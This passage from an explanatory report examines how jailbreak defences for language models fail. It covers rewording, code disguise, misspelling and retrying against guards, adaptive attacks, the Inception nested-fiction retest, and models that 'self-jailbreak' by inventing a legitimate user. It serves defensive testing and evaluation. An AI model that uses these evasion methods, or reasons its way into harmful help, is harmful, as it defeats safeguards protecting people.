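Some attackers will switch to an open model instead. The New York Times describes Heretic, a tool that strips the safeguards from open models with very little effort. If an open model can give the same help, rate limits on a commercial product won't stop attackers from getting it. Rate limits matter most for abilities that only the commercial model has, and a jailbreak that unlocks those abilities would also score highest for severity.

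### When rewording helps the attacker

Each new wording gives a fixed guard another chance to make a mistake. *Depth, Not Breadth* separated this effect from the effect of encoding, using Llama 3.1 8B. The figures below are the number of requests, out of 100, that drew at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts at that request.

| What the attacker sent | No defence | LlamaGuard-3 | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
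| The same plain request each time | 52 | 5 | 7 |
| A plain request, reworded each time | 69 | 52 | Not tested |
| The same code-disguised request each time | 95 | 13 | 67 |
| A code-disguised request, reworded each time | 99 | 57 | 74 |

Against LlamaGuard-3, rewording the disguised requests raised the number that worked from 13 to 57. Adding the code disguise to reworded requests raised it only from 52 to 57 (95% confidence interval for the change, −8 to +17). SAGE was instead vulnerable to the disguise, which raised its failures from seven to 67. Rewording the disguised requests made no clear difference.

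Changing the text of a request helps it get past a guard only if the change affects something that particular guard reacts to. Random misspellings and capital letters gave 100 versions of each request, but only 16 requests worked against LlamaGuard-3. In a separate comparison, rewording got 26 fewer requests than misspelling past one guard, but 33 more past another. A sweep that uses only one kind of change can therefore miss the kind that works.

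The researchers also tried to remove this variation before it reached the guard by standardising characters, capitals and spaces. All 100 misspelled versions were still different from each other afterwards, so the attacker had just as many chances. The input normalisation described earlier can undo a known encoding, but this simple form of it did not help against misspellings.

These levels depend on the judge, a small GPT-5 model. On code-disguised requests, its success count differed by up to 40 points from that of a guard used as a judge. Comparisons between rows are therefore more reliable than the individual figures.

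In the synonym test in *GuardrailAgent*, reworded prompts succeeded less often than the originals, which appears to contradict this result. The system first compares prompts with stored jailbreaks, then checks the remaining ones against descriptions of known attack methods.

| Stage | Reworded prompts | Original prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Got past the comparison with stored jailbreaks | 232 of 1,440 (16.1%) | Not reported |
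| Got past both input checks | 48 (3.3%) | 6.9% |
| Produced forbidden help | 20 (1.4%) | 4.9% |

Even after getting past both checks, only 42% of the reworded prompts worked, compared with about 71% of the originals. The target model, ChatGLM3-6B, had weak safeguards, which supports the researchers' suggestion that the synonyms damaged the attack.

Both results can be true because the two experiments gave the attacker different goals. *GuardrailAgent* stopped changing a prompt once it evaded the first check, whether or not the prompt could still get an answer. An attacker would keep going until the model gave the forbidden help. *Depth, Not Breadth* counted an attack on a request as successful if any of 100 attempts worked, which is closer to what such an attacker would experience.

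A rewording can therefore be less likely than the original to work on any one attempt and still help an attacker who can make many. If every rewording had an independent 1.4% chance of success, trying 50 would give about a 51% chance of at least one success. Real rewordings share weaknesses, so the actual chance would probably be lower, but an attacker would still have little reason to stop after the first one.

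Other results in *GuardrailAgent* support this. The system caught every prompt based on AIM and on a pretend developer mode, two old role-play scripts. Depending on the target model, it caught only 70% to 77% of attacks made with PAIR and 78% to 91% of those made with TAP, a similar method. The system learned the fixed scripts quickly because their wording barely changes, whereas PAIR and TAP keep revising the request, so their prompts vary much more.

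### Old techniques in new combinations

A fix can stop two attacks separately and fail when someone combines them. The main attack in *Depth, Not Breadth* combines two techniques that were already public, disguising a request as code and retrying until something works. SAGE did well against each technique alone, and its developers had reported that it stopped 99% of attacks on average.

| Target protected by SAGE | Code disguise, one attempt | Random misspellings, 100 attempts | Code disguise, 100 attempts | Code disguise, 100 attempts, with usable detail |
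|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 3% | 67% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8% | 0% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0% | 15% | 1% |

The last column is the most relevant to real harm because it counts a request only if at least one answer contained specific, usable information. Its figures for the first two models are about a third of the headline figures. On Gemma, one success is too few to distinguish from none.

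Part of the increase comes from retrying, since the first column counts one attempt and the later ones count 100. But when the researchers sent plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B 100 times each, only 7% worked, so the disguise was essential. Combining the disguise with retries also worked on 22% of requests to the 70B Llama model, so the weakness probably isn't limited to very small models.

Bugnot and colleagues (2026), whose work the paper cites, tried every ordered pair of 12 prompt changes on three models. Most pairs were no more successful than their separate changes, but a minority were. This fits the mixed results for role-play in Hindi and English, where a familiar script made some respelled requests easier to catch. A team closing a role-switching attack can't assume that adding an encoding makes the attack stronger, but it should test old scripts together with other known techniques,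 including ones that earlier fixes stopped.

Combining defences might help for the same reason. LlamaGuard-3 let through 13 requests hidden in the unchanging code disguise, while SAGE let through 67. With random misspellings, SAGE let through three and LlamaGuard-3 let through 16. The researchers suggest using both but did not test them together, and reworded code got past each one separately on more than half of the requests.

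### What happens when attackers study the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They tailored their attacks to each defence instead of replaying a fixed list of prompts, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers introducing them had reported success rates near zero.

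This is strong evidence that a low success rate on old prompts is a poor measure of how well a defence resists an attacker who can change them. However, Nasr and colleagues had considerable resources and mostly tested research defences, not complete commercial products with several layers of defence and account bans, so their result doesn't imply that an ordinary user would succeed 90% of the time against such a product.

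Anthropic's tests of its newer classifiers are the best evidence that a defense can hold against attackers who adapt, because the testers could study each refusal and change their approach. They had one serious success in about 198,000 attempts. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need about 137,000 attempts for a 50% chance of a serious success. A skilled attacker would learn from each failure, so this figure is a better guide to the average attempt than to the most capable attacker. It also applies only to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests that those classifiers cover.

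Attackers' claims of success need as much scrutiny as developers' claims to have closed a jailbreak category. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he had "liberated" it with several AI agents working together. SecurityWeek reported that he published screenshots and listed cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives among the subjects. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that his post did not demonstrate a jailbreak. To settle such a dispute, someone independent would have to rerun the prompts and have experts judge whether the answers gave real help.

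Developers can also automate the search for attacks. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* describes OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model that finds weaknesses in other models. OpenAI can then train a new model to resist the attacks GPT-Red finds and similar ones. Jasmine Cui, one of the role confusion researchers, objects that this amounts to giving the model a list of things it shouldn't do, and that no such list is exhaustive.

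Retrained guards catch some variants that nobody listed. But attacks collected before the fix don't measure how well a retrained model resists new ones. To measure that, a company has to run the automated attacker against the retrained model and give the attacker time to find a new approach.

### The Inception retest

Even the exact prompts in a report can start working again. The CERT Coordination Center credits David Kuzsmar with reporting Inception, the nested-fiction attack that worked on eight services, and notified Anthropic of it on March 6, 2025. The center's public warning says vendors changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but lists Anthropic's status as "unknown" and includes no statement from the company.

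iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report that links to an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, gives the researcher's account of what happened later. He had found seven kinds of jailbreak, two of which worked on Claude. He reported those two to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market launch in late 2026, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. He says that Anthropic did not answer his reports.

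This account comes from one person who is in a dispute with the company. If it is accurate, it is the most direct evidence that a role-switching fix can fail at the lowest level, where the team only has to stop a known prompt, but it wouldn't show which of several things went wrong.

| What may have happened | What stored tests would show |
|---|---|
| Anthropic closed the report without changing anything | The prompts worked on every version |
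| A fix worked, but a later release undid it | The prompts failed on the repaired version and worked on a later one |
| The fix made success rare, but not impossible | The prompts worked occasionally on every version after the fix |
| Anthropic judged the answers too minor to block | The prompts worked only for requests where the answer gave little real help |

The number of attempts also matters, because one success in 100 tries would be compatible with a fix that stopped 99% of attempts, while repeated success on the first try would not. The subject of the request matters too, because an attacker could gain much more from some answers than from others. Across the models he tested, the researcher's seven techniques had produced instructions for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on building a uranium enrichment plant. A company might sensibly give these different priorities, but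 marking a low-priority report "won't fix" would then be clearer than marking it "resolved".

### How a later release undoes a fix

A new model doesn't automatically inherit a refusal that its predecessor learned. The developer trains it on a different mixture of data, which has to include the old safety examples or others that teach the same behaviour. If the team fixed the old model with a late round of training and nobody added the examples from that round to the main collection, the next model may be trained without them.

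Harmless training can also weaken refusals. *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior* (Schneier, 2026) cites an October 2025 paper on "self-jailbreaking". The paper found that after training on mathematics or computer code, several open models reasoned their way into answering harmful requests. For instance, when asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, a model might assume, without being told, that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences.

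This is close to a role switch that the model performs for itself. In an ordinary attack, the user writes the story that makes the request seem legitimate, and a guard can check the prompt for signs of that story. Here the excuse appears only in the model's reasoning. Even after a safety team has blocked the invented lecturer attack, the next model could answer the same request without any mention of a lecturer in the prompt.

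The researchers also found that a small amount of safety training during the mathematics and coding work was enough to keep the models safe. The remedy may therefore be easy to apply, but a developer has to know that it is needed. The finding concerns harmful requests in general, so a team would still have to check whether the extra safety data preserves its fix for a particular role-switching script.

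A company can undo a fix without changing the model. It may loosen a guard's threshold after complaints about mistaken blocks, replace the guard with a cheaper one, or launch a new product that sends messages straight to the model. Anthropic has promised to refine Fable 5's new classifier, and has good reason to, but each adjustment could let some of the original attacks through again.

A fix can also stop working even if the safeguards stay the same, because a more capable model may correctly decode a variant that its predecessor garbled.

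### What to test at every release

Regression tests are the basic protection against all of this. The team should rerun each stored attack before every release, including releases that change only a guard or the system prompt.

The team needs to run each prompt enough times to tell whether a release has changed an attack's success rate. Suppose the rate rises from 1% to 5%. In a single run, the attack would still fail 95% of the time. With 60 runs, the team would see at least one success about 95% of the time, but it would also see one about 45% of the time if the rate were still 1%, so a single success wouldn't show that the rate had risen.

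| Test | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 1% | Chance of an alarm if it has risen to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, alarm at 1 success | 1% | 5% |
| 60 runs, alarm at 1 success | 45% | 95% |
| 60 runs, alarm at 3 successes | 2% | 58% |
| 200 runs, alarm at 6 successes | 2% | 94% |

These figures assume independent runs, so the real test may need more runs. A company with thousands of stored attacks might not be able to run each one 200 times for every small change. It could run each attack a few times, pool the results for attacks that share a cause, and save the 200-run test for severe attacks and new models.

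The team also has to choose which earlier result to compare each release with. If each release may score up to five percentage points below the previous one, the score could fall 20 points over four releases without any release failing. Comparing each release with the best result so far prevents this gradual decline.

A new model or guard may have trained on the stored prompts, so the team also needs to write new held-out variants for each major release after training has finished. If a variant succeeds and the team uses it to repair the model, it becomes a regression test and the team has to write a new held-out variant to replace it.

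If the stored attack prompts fail but fresh variants work, the fix now covers only the stored wording. If both work, the release has probably lost the fix entirely. If both fail, the team still has to rerun its harmless role-plays, because a model that refuses to play any fictional character would pass both tests.

A release test for the invented lecturer attack might include the original prompt, several old variants, new variants in other languages and encodings, and a few combinations with older techniques. The team would run these prompts on the complete product and on each layer separately.

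### Why outsiders should retest

A company tends to base its tests on its own beliefs about why an attack worked. If the team thinks a lecturer persona was the cause, it will test new lecturer personas. The person who found the attack may know about other versions that aren't in the report, and an independent tester has no stake in keeping the report closed.

Outside testers are most useful after the company believes a fix is finished. The company should tell the person who reported the attack which model and product versions contain the fix, invite another attempt, and reopen the report if the attack works again. It should also give testers permission to make many attempts, because its account bans could otherwise stop them before they learn anything. Outside testers can't replace regression tests, because they don't see every release in advance and can't switch off individual guards.

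Public records need retest dates for the same reason. The CERT Coordination Center last revised its warning about Inception on April 29, 2025, four days after publishing it. Its statement that vendors had changed their services may have been correct then, but a customer can't use it to judge whether a model released the following year resists the attack. A more useful entry would list the version tested, the number of attempts and successes, and the date of the last test by someone outside the company.
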